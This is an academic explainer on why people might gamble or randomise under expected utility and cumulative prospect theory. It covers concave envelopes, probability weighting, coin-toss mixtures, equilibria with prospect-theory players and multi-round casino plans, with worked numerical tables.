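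Hartley and Farrell (2002), in *Can Expected Utility Theory Explain Gambling?*, are more favourable to gambling. They find that even when interest and discount rates are equal, people want to gamble unless their income takes one of a finite set of values. The results probably differ because of the length of the horizon. Over two years, the person in the holiday example can take no holidays, one or two. Within the range of incomes where gambling could help, saving therefore matches the best bet only if income is exactly £225, £375 or £525 a year. With an infinite number of years, a patient person can arrange years of high and low spending to match any average. Hartley and Farrell also show that people may keep gambling if the borrowing rate is above their discount rate and the saving rate is below it.

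This reply shows that people who can borrow and save sometimes still want to gamble. In the holiday example, though, the remaining gain is only 0.002 a year, so the explanation is much more convincing for people who cannot borrow cheaply.

Crossley and colleagues looked for such people in the British Household Panel Survey. Among households that were probably short of credit, a lottery win raised purchases of durable goods five times as much as another windfall of the same size, such as an inheritance. Other households showed no difference. Credit-constrained lottery players also spent more of their other windfalls on durables than non-players did, which would not be explained by people feeling freer to spend lottery winnings. This suggests that people near the threshold for a large purchase are more likely to play.

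The study does not claim that this is the main reason people gamble, and its model assumes a fair ticket. The person who wants a holiday would never buy a ticket that returned only half its price on average. The model could explain why people buy tickets with poor odds only if the large purchase mattered more than it does in that example.

A decision about timing can have the same effect as a large purchase. Henderson and Hobson (2011), in *Risk Aversion, Indivisible Timing Options and Gambling*, consider a risk-averse owner who must sell a whole asset now or later. In a scaled-up version of their numerical example, the asset sells for £100,000 today. Later it will sell for £400,000 with probability 3/4 and £50,000 with probability 1/4. The owner has logarithmic utility and debts of £62,240, so she cannot risk waiting, because a price of £50,000 would leave her unable to pay them.

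A roughly even bet helps her. If she wins, her debts fall to £44,960 and she keeps the asset. If she loses, they rise to £80,660 and she sells at once. The chance to bet is worth £12,380 to her, about a third of her net wealth. The value of selling and the value of waiting are each concave in her wealth, but the larger of the two need not be. She would gain nothing from the bet if she could sell part of the asset, or if her attitude to a given risk did not change with her wealth.

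### Markets as a source of randomness

An investor with a non-concave utility function rarely needs to add a separate gamble, because share prices are already random. In a complete market, the investor can buy a payoff tied to any possible course of prices. The pricing kernel is the price of a dollar paid in a given state of the market, divided by the probability of that state. It varies between states and is usually high when the market has done badly.

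The investor's budget limits the total cost of the payoffs, averaged over states. The tangent-line method therefore applies in each state separately, with a price of y times the pricing kernel. With the S-shaped utility above, the investor compares this price with the slope of the line, 1.059:

- If the price is lower, the investor ends with a gain of 1/(4 × price²), which is at least 0.22.
- If it is higher, the investor ends with the maximum loss of 4.

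The investor never aims for anything in between. If the pricing kernel varies continuously, an exact tie has probability zero, so the investor does not need to randomise even to break ties. Replacing u with û then leaves the best portfolio unchanged. This is the concavification principle. Zhu and colleagues credit Jennifer Carpenter's 2000 work with first applying it to S-shaped utility in a complete market.

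If shares earn no more than cash on average, every state has the same price, and all of them can tie. The investor can then bet on any set of market outcomes with a total probability of 0.71. The market outcome provides the randomness, and other traders take the opposite side of the bet.

Liu and colleagues prove that before the final date, the value of wealth to such an investor is strictly concave, even if u is not. Adding a fair bet before that date would only make the investor worse off, because the planned trades already provide the randomness the investor wants.

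The best-known application is managers' pay. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) studies a manager who earns a fixed wage plus a share of any firm value above a set level. Suppose the wage is $1 million, the share is 1% of any value above $100 million, and the manager's utility is the square root of pay in millions of dollars, so the manager is risk-averse about pay. If the firm is worth $100 million, playing safe gives a utility of 1.

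The manager's utility as a function of the firm's value is flat up to $100 million, and its envelope is a straight line from $0 to $400 million. The best fair bet makes the firm worth $400 million with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. This bet raises the manager's expected utility to 1.25, the same utility a sure salary of $1.56 million would give, but it exposes the owners to a 75% chance of losing everything.

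### When to sell

The envelope also gives a selling rule when a price is as likely to rise as to fall and the investor can wait as long as necessary. The investor should hold the asset while its value lies under a straight part of the envelope, and sell as soon as it reaches either end. In the S-shaped example, an investor who is down by 1 holds until they are up by 0.22 or down by 4. The price path supplies the randomness, so this deterministic rule achieves the full value of −0.82. If the price drifts, the same method works after rescaling the price so that the chance of reaching one level before another is again proportional to the distance from the other.

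This rule sells after a small gain but holds through large losses. Economists call this the disposition effect, and S-shaped utility is a common explanation for it. The explanation is weaker if the investor can sell and reinvest. *Realization Utility with Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2014) models investors who feel gains and losses only when they sell, and then reinvest. A more pronounced S-shape hardly changes the gain at which they sell, but makes them much more willing to sell at a loss. Selling at a loss resets the reference point, and the steep utility of small gains makes reinvesting attractive.

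Loss aversion limits this effect. In one of the paper's examples, investors sell at a loss only if losses weigh less than about 2.53 times as much as gains. At that critical weight, selling once the asset has fallen to about 17% of its reference value is as good as never selling at a loss. The envelope of the utility from a single sale would not show any of this, because it leaves out the value of what the investor does next.

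### Where the envelope needs care

Since û is never below u, replacing u with û can overstate what an investor can achieve but never understate it. The result is exact if the best plan under û never leaves the investor at a level where û is above u. The difficulties below concern whether such a plan exists and how to find it.

*Behavioral Participating Insurance* (2026) relies on the pricing kernel's continuous distribution to justify the replacement. With only a few possible market outcomes, the investor may be unable to get the right probabilities. Suppose the person at −1 can take just one even-odds bet, of any size. The best stake, 5/3, gives an expected utility of −1.22 instead of −0.82. Tossing a private coin to choose the stake would not help. With enough rounds of even-odds betting, the person could get as close to −0.82 as they liked.

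Dehm, Nguyen and Stadje (2020), in *Non-concave expected utility optimization with uncertain time horizon*, show that concavification still works for a random end date if market prices determine it, but can give a poor strategy if the date is independent of the market, as with an investor's death. An investor who may have another year to trade might reasonably hold an amount that lies under a straight part of the envelope. If the investment then ends, the investor gets only u from that amount, not û. Dehm and colleagues instead work backwards from the last possible date, one period at a time.

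The principle may also fail if investors cannot trade every risk or face limits on what they hold. *Deep Learning Methods for S Shaped Utility Maximisation with a Random Reference Point* (Davey and Zheng, 2024) studies an investor who wants to beat a randomly moving benchmark. If shares can fully hedge the benchmark, the investor ends either with nothing or ahead of the benchmark by a definite margin, and the envelope gives the right answer. If shares cannot fully hedge it, the paper leaves open whether the original and concavified problems have the same value.

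Researchers sometimes use the envelope in such markets anyway, because the original problem is hard to solve. *Portfolio selection with exogenous and endogenous transaction costs* (2025) does so in a model with trading costs and changing volatility. S-shaped utility can leave the model's main equation without a unique solution, so the paper replaces the utility with an envelope that is linear up to a wealth of about 5.48.

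Finally, investors may not know the probabilities. In *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity*, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an investor who is unsure of a share's average return and dislikes that uncertainty. This makes the investor's objective nonlinear in the probabilities of the possible returns, so they first rewrite the problem as a search for the most damaging belief about returns, with an ordinary expected-utility problem inside it, and then apply the envelope. For a manager with option-like pay, the resulting pessimism reduces risky investment and narrows the range of market conditions in which the manager gambles.

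## Write out the CPT value and find what rewards mixing

For someone whose valuation is linear in the probabilities, the concave envelope gives the highest value a fair bet can achieve. CPT valuations are not linear in the probabilities, so randomising with a private coin can be enough to beat every deterministic choice, and writing out the formula shows when.

### The formula term by term

Let the reference point be $0. A gain of x then has utility x^α and a loss of x has utility −λx^β. Exponents below 1 make the curve S-shaped, and a λ above 1 is loss aversion. The weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman used for gains is

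w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with exponent δ in place of γ. An exponent of 1 gives w(p) = p, and lower exponents bend the curve more. Below about 0.3, the function no longer increases everywhere in p.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

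The CPT value is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by a decision weight. For a gain, the weight is w⁺ applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ applied to the chance of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is w⁻ applied to the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ applied to the chance of doing strictly worse.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with a die. The player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and loses it if it is odd. With the median parameters, the calculation is:

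| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is −1.44, so this player refuses a game that pays $0.50 on average. Without loss aversion the total would be +0.27. All six outcomes are equally likely, but the best and the worst have much more weight than the others. The weights add up to 0.87 instead of 1, because gains and losses have separate weighting functions.

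The original 1979 version of prospect theory weighted each probability separately, which can lead to absurd choices. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, give an example adapted from John Quiggin, in which a lottery has ten equally likely prizes, all slightly below $100. Each 10% chance has a weight of about 0.19, so the weights add up to almost 1.9, and the person prefers the lottery to a sure $100. CPT rules this out because its weights on gains can never add up to more than 1.

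### What a coin changes

The effect of mixing is easier to see if we regroup the sum by steps in the gain. In the die game, a gain of $6 consists of three steps: from $0 to $2, from $2 to $4, and from $4 to $6. Each step adds some utility, and the player has some probability of completing it.

Suppose a coin picks the first of two options with probability t and the second otherwise. List every gain that either option can give, from smallest to largest, and let sᵢ be the utility added by the i-th step. Let aᵢ be the chance of climbing at least that far under the first option, and bᵢ the chance under the second. For losses, let ℓⱼ be the utility lost at the j-th step down, including loss aversion, and let cⱼ and dⱼ be the chances of falling at least that far. The mixture is then worth

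V(t) = Σ sᵢ w⁺(taᵢ + (1 − t)bᵢ) − Σ ℓⱼ w⁻(tcⱼ + (1 − t)dⱼ)

Tossing the coin averages the chances inside the brackets but doesn't change the steps sᵢ and ℓⱼ, so utility affects V(t) only through fixed positive multipliers. V(t) can therefore be nonlinear only if w⁺ or w⁻ is nonlinear, no matter how S-shaped the utility function is.

### The curvature rule

If w⁺ is concave between aᵢ and bᵢ, w⁺ of the averaged chance is at least the average of w⁺(aᵢ) and w⁺(bᵢ), so the coin raises that term above its average across the two options. If w⁺ is convex there, the coin lowers it. The loss terms are subtracted, so the reverse holds and the coin helps where w⁻ is convex.

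An inverse-S weighting function is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones. With the median parameters, it switches at a probability of about 0.43 for gains and 0.45 for losses. CPT therefore rewards mixing for unlikely gains and likely losses, and penalises it for likely gains and unlikely losses.

The table shows the certainty equivalents for all four cases, calculated with the median parameters. The choices between losses mirror those between gains.

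| Options | First | Second | Even toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $100, or 3% chance of winning $200 | $14.8 | $14.7 | $16.8 |
| 60% chance of winning $200 and otherwise $100, or 93% chance of winning $200 | $146.4 | $145.6 | $136.4 |
| 10% chance of losing $100, or 3% chance of losing $200 | −$13.4 | −$11.5 | −$13.8 |
| 60% chance of losing $200 and otherwise $100, or 93% chance of losing $200 | −$150.8 | −$158.9 | −$148.4 |

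In the first and last rows the toss is better than both options, and in the middle two it is worse than both.

People also tend to seek risk in the two cases where CPT rewards mixing. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study made risk-seeking choices 78% of the time for gains with a probability of at most 0.1, and 87% of the time for losses with a probability of at least 0.5. The figures were 10% for likely gains and 20% for unlikely losses. The curvature of the weighting functions contributes to both the risk seeking and the reward for mixing, but the two don't overlap exactly because the utility function also affects how much risk people take.

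Many choices involve both likely and unlikely gains, so mixing raises some terms of the CPT value and lowers others. In an example from Phade and Anantharam, mixing lowers the value from 2.000 to 1.985. The first lottery pays 4.6 or 0 with equal probability, and the second pays 3.3 or 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a 25% chance of the top prize, where w⁺ is concave, and this adds 0.118 compared with the average of the two lotteries. But it also cuts the chance of getting at least 1 from 100% under the second lottery to 75%, where w⁺ is mostly convex, and this subtracts 0.133.

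### When a mixture beats the better option

The curvature rule compares a mixture with the average of its two options, but the person could take the better option. Beating the average is therefore enough only when the options are equally good. Otherwise, the benefit of mixing has to exceed the value given up by sometimes getting the worse one.

Mixing two options never helps if one dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of gain and avoiding every level of loss. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Phade and Anantharam, 2017) notes that moving probability from one outcome to a better one always raises the CPT value. Mixing in a dominated option moves probability from better outcomes to worse ones, so it can't raise the CPT value. Randomising therefore can't help someone choosing between sure amounts of money, or between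 a 10% and a 5% chance of the same prize. It can help only if each option has some advantage over the other, such as a larger top prize.

When neither option dominates, a slope test shows whether a little mixing helps. Suppose the second option is the better one, so the person starts at t = 0. A small chance of switching to the first option raises the value if

Σ sᵢ w⁺′(bᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ) > Σ ℓⱼ w⁻′(dⱼ)(cⱼ − dⱼ)

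where w⁺′ and w⁻′ are the slopes of the weighting functions. If every term of V(t) is concave, failing this test means that no coin helps. Otherwise a larger value of t may still work, and the only safe method is to compute V(t) over the whole range from 0 to 1.

Alice's choice between a 34% chance of $20,000 and a 17% chance of $30,000 illustrates the test. If a coin picks the $30,000 lottery for her one time in 17, her chance of $30,000 rises from 0 to 1%, where her weighting function is very steep. This adds about 87 units of value. Her chance of winning at least $20,000 falls from 34% to 33%, where the function is much flatter, which reduces the value by about 17 units.

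All of Alice's probabilities lie in the concave part of her weighting function, so her V(t) has a single peak. Phade and Anantharam calculate that the best coin picks the $30,000 lottery 4% of the time, but they make the same error here as in their value for the mixture. With the correct cumulative probability, the best coin picks that lottery about 15% of the time. The mixture then has a CPT value of 1,046, equivalent to receiving about $5,950 for certain, compared with about $5,400 for the better lottery alone.

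The weighting functions of Tversky and Kahneman and of Drazen Prelec, whose form Alice uses, are infinitely steep at a probability of zero. Suppose the best option gives no chance of some large prize, but another option gives some chance of it without adding a new level of loss or making a certain gain uncertain. Then, because of this steepness, switching to the other option with a small enough probability always helps, whatever the utility function.

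That prediction depends on the least reliable part of the curve. Tversky and Kahneman say that their formula fits the data well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Someone who ignores a 1% chance would gain nothing from Alice's original coin.

### Weighting functions that never reward a coin

Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, proves the general version of the curvature rule for rank-dependent utility, a close relative of CPT that has no reference point and applies one weighting function to the chance of doing at least a given amount well. Under this theory:

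- A valuation is quasi-convex exactly when the weighting function is convex.
- It is quasi-concave, meaning that no mixture is worth less than the worse of its components, exactly when the weighting function is concave.
- It satisfies betweenness exactly when the weighting function is linear.

One direction of the first result is easy to prove. A convex weighting function makes every term of V(t) convex, so V is convex and therefore quasi-convex. The converse is harder because quasi-convexity is usually weaker than convexity. For example, √x is quasi-convex because it is increasing, but its graph is concave. Wakker shows that the two properties are equivalent under rank-dependent utility.

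For lotteries with only gains, CPT is the same as rank-dependent utility with the weighting function w⁺. For lotteries with only losses, the weighting function is instead 1 − w⁻(1 − p), which is convex exactly when w⁻ is concave. Together, these facts imply that a coin never helps a CPT agent if w⁺ is convex and w⁻ is concave. If either condition fails, a coin helps in some choice.

An agent who passes the test is a pessimist who underweights the chance of every gain and overweights the chance of every loss. An inverse-S function fails the test for both gains and losses. The result also covers choices among more than two options, since Henderson and colleagues show by induction that, under a quasi-convex valuation, a mixture of several lotteries is never worth more than the best of them. Tse (2016), in *Dynamic Economic Decision Problems under Behavioural Preferences and Market Imperfections*,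 traces the link between concave weighting and the benefit of mixing to Wakker's work on single choices, and argues that similar reasoning applies to gambles over time.

Phade and Anantharam prove a related theorem for CPT itself, with gains and losses together. A CPT agent satisfies betweenness only if both weighting functions are linear, which makes the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Their proof takes two lotteries over the same pair of prizes, one with a better chance of the larger prize and the other with a better chance of winning something. For any such probabilities, some pair of prizes makes the two lotteries tie. Betweenness then requires every mixture of them to tie as well, which constrains w⁺ at each set of probabilities. Together, these constraints force w⁺(1/2) = 1/2. The same argument works inside any smaller interval, so w⁺(p) = p at p = 1/4, 3/4, and every other point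 reached by repeated halving. Since w⁺ is continuous, w⁺(p) = p everywhere, and the same argument applies to w⁻.

Some other theories, such as Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, are non-linear in the probabilities but satisfy betweenness, so randomising never helps under them. No version of CPT has both properties. However, violating betweenness doesn't mean that randomising helps, because the thorough pessimist violates it by disliking mixtures. Laboratory violations of betweenness therefore support this explanation of randomising only if people prefer the mixture to each of the options in it.

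### Two opposite uses of "convex"

These papers use "convex" differently, so readers can easily get the sign wrong. Wakker uses it to describe the shape of the value function, and a person with quasi-convex preferences in his sense never gains from tossing a coin. *Deliberate Randomization under Risk* (Loseto and Lucia, 2023) follows the experimental literature and uses it to describe the set of lotteries at least as good as a given one, which is convex when the value function is quasi-concave. A person with convex preferences in this sense finds any mixture of two equally good lotteries at least as good as either one, and so may gain from tossing a coin.

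Loseto and Lucia model convex preferences with an agent who has several utility functions and values each lottery at the lowest certainty equivalent they give. Henderson and colleagues give an example with two utility functions. Under one, the first option is worth more than some sum of money and the second is worth less. Under the other, the reverse is true. The best mixing probability makes the two certainty equivalents equal, and the mixture is better than either option. Loseto and Lucia also prove that someone with two utility functions never needs to randomise over more than two actions, so they should never pay to include a third.

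An inverse-S CPT agent can like a toss between unlikely gains and dislike one between likely gains, as the table of four choices shows, so it has neither kind of preference.

A similar reversal affects the word "pessimism". Wakker's pessimist dislikes mixing, but the pessimist in the urn game, where the proportions of coloured balls were unknown, liked it. Wakker explains that the urn player is neutral towards known probabilities and pessimistic only about unknown ones. Flipping a coin helps that player by replacing unknown odds with known ones, but it doesn't benefit someone who is pessimistic about known odds.

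### One bet

A single even-odds bet shows both the reward for mixing and its limits. Suppose an agent can win or lose $1 with equal probability, or decline and get $0. The agent's loss aversion is 1.5, and the weighting exponents are 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, so the agent distorts chances of winning far more than chances of losing. If the agent plays with probability t, the chances of winning and losing are both t/2, and the value is

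V(t) = w⁺(t/2) − 1.5 w⁻(t/2)

The exponents α and β drop out, because 1 to any power is 1.

| Chance of playing | Chance of winning, and of losing | Gain term | Loss term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.062 | −0.013 | 0.049 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.120 | −0.053 | 0.067 |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.198 | −0.182 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.268 | −0.404 | −0.136 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.354 | −0.744 | −0.391 |

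Always playing is much worse than declining, but playing about 5% of the time is better than either. Any chance of playing up to about 23% is better than declining. The agent treats a 2.5% chance of winning as if it were 12%, and a 2.5% chance of losing as if it were 3.6%, which more than makes up for loss aversion. With linear weighting, the value would be −0.25t, and the agent would decline.

The example works because the two weighting functions differ so much. Both are concave for small probabilities, so the gain term rewards mixing while the loss term penalises it. If the two functions were the same, the value would be −0.5w(t/2), and no coin would help, however strongly the agent distorted small probabilities.

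In Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, the two exponents are much closer, at 0.61 and 0.69. With their median parameters, the agent would ideally play this bet about once in 60,000 opportunities. Even for a stake of $1,000, being able to mix this way is worth less than 3 cents. The formula still ranks a coin toss above both declining and playing, but the gain is so small, and the probabilities so far below the range where the formula fits well, that this is almost no evidence about behaviour. The first row of the table of four choices is better evidence that mixing can matter, because the same median parameters give a gain of about 14% there.

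### What the S-shape adds

Probability weighting bends V(t), and the utility function determines how much each bend counts. Concave utility for gains makes the higher steps smaller. With an exponent of 0.88, the second $100 of a gain adds 84% as much utility as the first, so an extra chance of a large prize counts for less than it would if utility were linear. For losses, the S-shape makes the deeper steps smaller, so an extra chance of a very large loss also counts for less. Loss aversion multiplies every loss step by the same factor.

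These effects change the best coin. If Alice's utility were linear, she would value the $20,000 lottery at $7,023 and the $30,000 lottery at $7,328, so her preference between them would reverse. The best coin would then give her the $30,000 lottery about 25% of the time instead of 15%. The mixture would be worth $7,871, so mixing would still help her, by about 7% instead of 10%.

In the one-bet example, raising loss aversion from 1.5 to 2.25 cuts the optimal probability of playing from about 5% to 2.4%, and the CPT value from 0.067 to 0.048. The size of the stake affects this probability when α and β differ, but not when they are equal, because the gain and loss terms then grow in proportion.

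Utility can also remove the benefit of mixing in a particular choice by making one option so much better that no mixture beats it, or create a benefit by bringing the two options close to a tie. So whether a CPT model predicts randomising depends on the utility function as well as the probability weighting.

### Players in games

In game theory, a mixed strategy can mean that a player really uses a random device, or that the player chooses a definite action the other players can't predict, so the probabilities describe only the other players' uncertainty. Under expected utility, both interpretations give the same equilibria, because a player who is indifferent between two actions is also indifferent between them and any mixture of them. Phade and Anantharam point out that this indifference can fail under CPT, where the player may strictly prefer the mixture or strictly prefer to avoid it.

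Alice's lotteries can arise in such a game. Suppose she thinks her opponent, Bob, will choose his three actions with probabilities of 17%, 17% and 66%. One of her actions wins $20,000 against either of his first two, and the other wins $30,000 against only the first. If she has to pick an action herself, the $20,000 one is best. With the same beliefs about Bob, she does better still by letting a coin decide, provided she is bound by the result, and no other device would be better.

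Metzger and Rieger assume that players have no randomising device to commit to. A player applies the weighting function to the opponents' probabilities, finds the CPT value of each of their own actions, and averages these values using the unweighted probabilities of their own mixed strategy. The average is linear in those probabilities, so mixing can never be strictly better than the best single action, and every finite game has an equilibrium if reference points vary continuously with the players' strategies. This is a reasonable model of players who are merely unpredictable, but it would leave out the benefit of mixing to a player who can commit to a device and judges the resulting lottery as a whole.

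Phade and Anantharam call a strategy that uses such a device a black-box strategy. They distinguish four kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | What each player chooses | What the others believe | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | An action | They know the action | No |
| Mixed action | An action | They are unsure which action | Yes |
| Black-box | A device with set probabilities | They know the probabilities | No |
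| Mixed black-box | A device with set probabilities | They are unsure which probabilities | Yes |

Any pure equilibrium remains an equilibrium when players can use randomising devices. If a player knows what everyone else will do, each action leads to a sure payoff, and tossing a coin to choose between sure payoffs never helps. So a coin can help a CPT player only if the player is uncertain about what the others will do.

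A black-box equilibrium may not exist, because a small change in beliefs can make a player's best way of randomising jump. In Phade and Anantharam's example, the first player can choose an action that pays 4 or 0, or one that pays 3 or 1. Each action pays the lower amount if the second player moves right. When the chance of that is below 34%, the first player does best by taking the 4-or-0 action every time. Above 34%, the best plan jumps to taking the 3-or-1 action at least 99.6% of the time. Taking the 4-or-0 action the rest of the time gives the first player a tiny chance of winning 4, which the player overweights.

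The second player maximises expected payoff and prefers to move right against the 4-or-0 action and left against the 3-or-1 action. This player will mix only if the two actions are equally likely, and none of the first player's best plans makes them equally likely. At 34%, however, the first player is indifferent between two devices, one that never selects the 3-or-1 action and one that selects it 99.6% of the time. If the second player thinks each device is about equally likely, the two actions also seem equally likely, and the result is a mixed black-box equilibrium.

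The difficulty arises when players rank some mixtures of equally good options below the options themselves. Loseto and Lucia find that the usual conditions for a Nash equilibrium still hold for players with convex preferences, who never do this. They also identify equilibria in which both players strictly prefer randomising to any action they might end up playing, which cannot happen when both maximise expected utility.

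## Add coin tosses to a gamble of several rounds

When a gamble has several rounds, the gambler chooses among complete plans for when to stop. Each plan produces one final lottery, which a CPT gambler values just as in a single choice. Different plans can turn the same series of bets into very different final lotteries, and plans that also use coin tosses make more lotteries possible.

### How a plan builds a skewed lottery

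In Barberis's casino model, the gambler can make at most five even-odds $1 bets. His reference point is the money he arrives with. He values the total he leaves with, not each win or loss along the way. He may later want to change the plan he makes on arrival, but suppose for now that he can commit to it.

Because every bet is fair, every plan wins $0 on average. With at most two bets, a gambler without a coin has five plans to choose from:

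| Plan | Final winnings and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 for certain |
| One bet | +$1 (50%), −$1 (50%) |
| Loss-exit: leave after a loss, play on after a win | +$2 (25%), $0 (25%), −$1 (50%) |
| Gain-exit: leave after a win, play on after a loss | +$1 (50%), $0 (25%), −$2 (25%) |
| Both bets | +$2 (25%), $0 (50%), −$2 (25%) |

The loss-exit plan caps the loss at $1 and keeps a chance of a larger win. The gain-exit plan is its mirror image, with a likely small win and a less likely larger loss.

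Extra rounds make the loss-exit lottery more lopsided. Hu (2016), in *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting*, gives the example of a gambler with six rounds, a utility exponent of 0.9, loss aversion of 2.25 and a weighting exponent of 0.4. If he decides only by the round and his current winnings, without tossing a coin, he can do no better than to leave if he loses the first bet or his winnings fall back to zero, and otherwise play to the end.

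| Final winnings | Probability | Decision weight | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 1.6% | 0.124 | 5.02 | 0.62 |
| +$4 | 6.3% | 0.053 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| +$2 | 7.8% | 0.024 | 1.87 | 0.05 |
| $0 | 34.4% | | 0 | 0 |
| −$1 | 50.0% | 0.268 | −2.25 | −0.60 |

The plan is worth 0.25 to him, even though a single bet is worth −0.33. Most of the value comes from the 1.6% chance of winning all six bets, which he weights as if it were 12.4%. With linear weighting, the same plan would be worth −0.68. Barberis used this to explain why a CPT gambler might enter a casino that offers only even-odds bets. A plan for when to leave can make the gambler's overall winnings skewed even though the individual bets aren't.

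With no deadline, even Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters are enough to make a series of fair bets attractive. Suppose the gambler stops once he is $1 down or has reached a target gain. If the target is $100, his chance of reaching it is 1 in 101. The plan's value under cumulative prospect theory is −0.42 with a target of $10, 1.04 with $100, and 4.08 with $1,000. The $1,000 plan is as good to him as almost $5 for certain.

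He can keep raising the target. The chance of reaching a high target a is about 1/a, which his weighting function turns into roughly a^(−0.61). Winning a adds a^0.88 to his utility. The product grows like a^0.27, so there is no best plan. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any gambler whose utility exponent for gains is above his weighting exponent for gains. None of these plans needs a coin, so a CPT gambler's willingness to enter a casino is not evidence that he wants to randomise by tossing his own coin.

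### Two rounds with a coin

A coin can also bring someone into the casino who would otherwise stay out. Hu and colleagues find that some gamblers with a coin will enter even if they can play only once. With one round, the coin helps only a gambler who inflates small chances of winning much more than small chances of losing, as in the earlier one-bet example. A gambler who weights both in the same way needs at least two rounds. Hu and colleagues explain the one-round result by saying that the coin produces the skewed lottery immediately, but a coin cannot skew a single even-odds bet, because the chances of winning and losing $1 stay equal.

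Henderson, Hobson and Tse study such a gambler in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, and Tse gives the details of the two-round case. In the main example, the utility exponent is 0.5, loss aversion is 1.15, and the weighting exponent is 0.5 for both gains and losses. Staying out is worth 0. The other four plans without a coin are worth less, and the best of them, the loss-exit plan, is worth −0.028.

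With a coin, the gambler does best to enter with probability 0.47. If he loses the first bet, he leaves. If he wins it, he plays again with probability 0.45. The evening can then go in five ways:

| What happens | Calculation | Probability | Final winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stays out | 1 − 0.47 | 0.530 | $0 |
| He enters, loses and leaves | 0.47 × 0.5 | 0.235 | −$1 |
| He enters, wins and leaves | 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.55 | 0.129 | +$1 |
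| He enters, wins, plays again and wins | 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 | 0.053 | +$2 |
| He enters, wins, plays again and loses | 0.47 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 | 0.053 | $0 |

His chance of winning at least $1 is 0.182, which he weights as 0.241. His chance of winning $2 is 0.053, which he weights as 0.159, and the second dollar adds 0.414 to utility. His chance of losing $1 is 0.235, which he weights as 0.262. The value of the plan is therefore

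0.241 + 0.414 × 0.159 − 1.15 × 0.262 ≈ 0.005

which is slightly better than staying out.

He needs both coin tosses to make the plan's value positive. Suppose he always enters and tosses a coin only after a win. Playing again 45% of the time, instead of always, cuts his chance of winning $2 from 25% to about 11%, but raises his chance of winning at least $1 from 25% to about 39%. This raises the value of the loss-exit plan from −0.028 to −0.006, but no probability of playing again makes it positive.

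The toss at the door then scales down all his chances of winning and losing. Entering only 47% of the time reduces the weighted gains by 23% and the weighted loss by 26%. The gains fall by less because his chances of winning at least $1 and of winning $2 are both smaller than his chance of losing, and he is less sensitive to proportional changes in small chances. This raises the value from −0.006 to 0.005. The toss at the door is not enough by itself either, because if he always followed one of the other four plans after entering, he would do best never to enter.

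Tse explains that the only weights that matter in a two-round game without a coin are those on probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2. A coin lets the gambler give the final outcomes much smaller probabilities, where the weighting function is steepest, and Tse finds that gamblers then enter for a wider range of parameters. In the main example, the coin raises the level of loss aversion below which the gambler would enter from about 1.07 to about 1.17. Both figures are far below Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25, so few people with this utility and weighting would enter a two-round game.

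Tse also gives two examples in which the gambler would enter even without a coin. The weighting exponent is again 0.5, and the last column shows the plan's CPT value.

| Utility exponent, loss aversion | Best plan without a coin | Chance of entering | Chance of playing again after a win | Chance of playing again after a loss | Value with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.15 | Stay out, worth 0 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.005 |
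| 0.95, 1.45 | Loss-exit, worth 0.005 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 0.3, 1.05 | Gain-exit, worth 0.007 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.027 |

In the last two rows, the coin changes the plan but doesn't reverse it. The loss-exit gambler still leaves after a loss and usually plays on after a win, but he enters only about half the time. The gain-exit gambler always enters and usually leaves after a win. He occasionally plays again, which gives him a 3.5% chance of winning $2, and he weights that chance as if it were almost 14%.

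### Switch off one part of CPT at a time

The main example combines S-shaped utility, loss aversion and probability weighting. Removing one of them at a time shows what each contributes. In the table, "linear utility" means that an extra dollar counts the same however large the gain or loss already is, but losses still count 1.15 times as much as gains.

| Plan | Full CPT | No weighting | Linear utility | No loss aversion |
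|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bet | −0.053 | −0.075 | −0.053 | 0 |
| Loss-exit | −0.028 | −0.221 | 0.129 | 0.025 |
| Gain-exit | −0.082 | 0.093 | −0.263 | −0.025 |
| Both bets | −0.057 | −0.053 | −0.080 | 0 |
| Best plan with a coin | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.049 |

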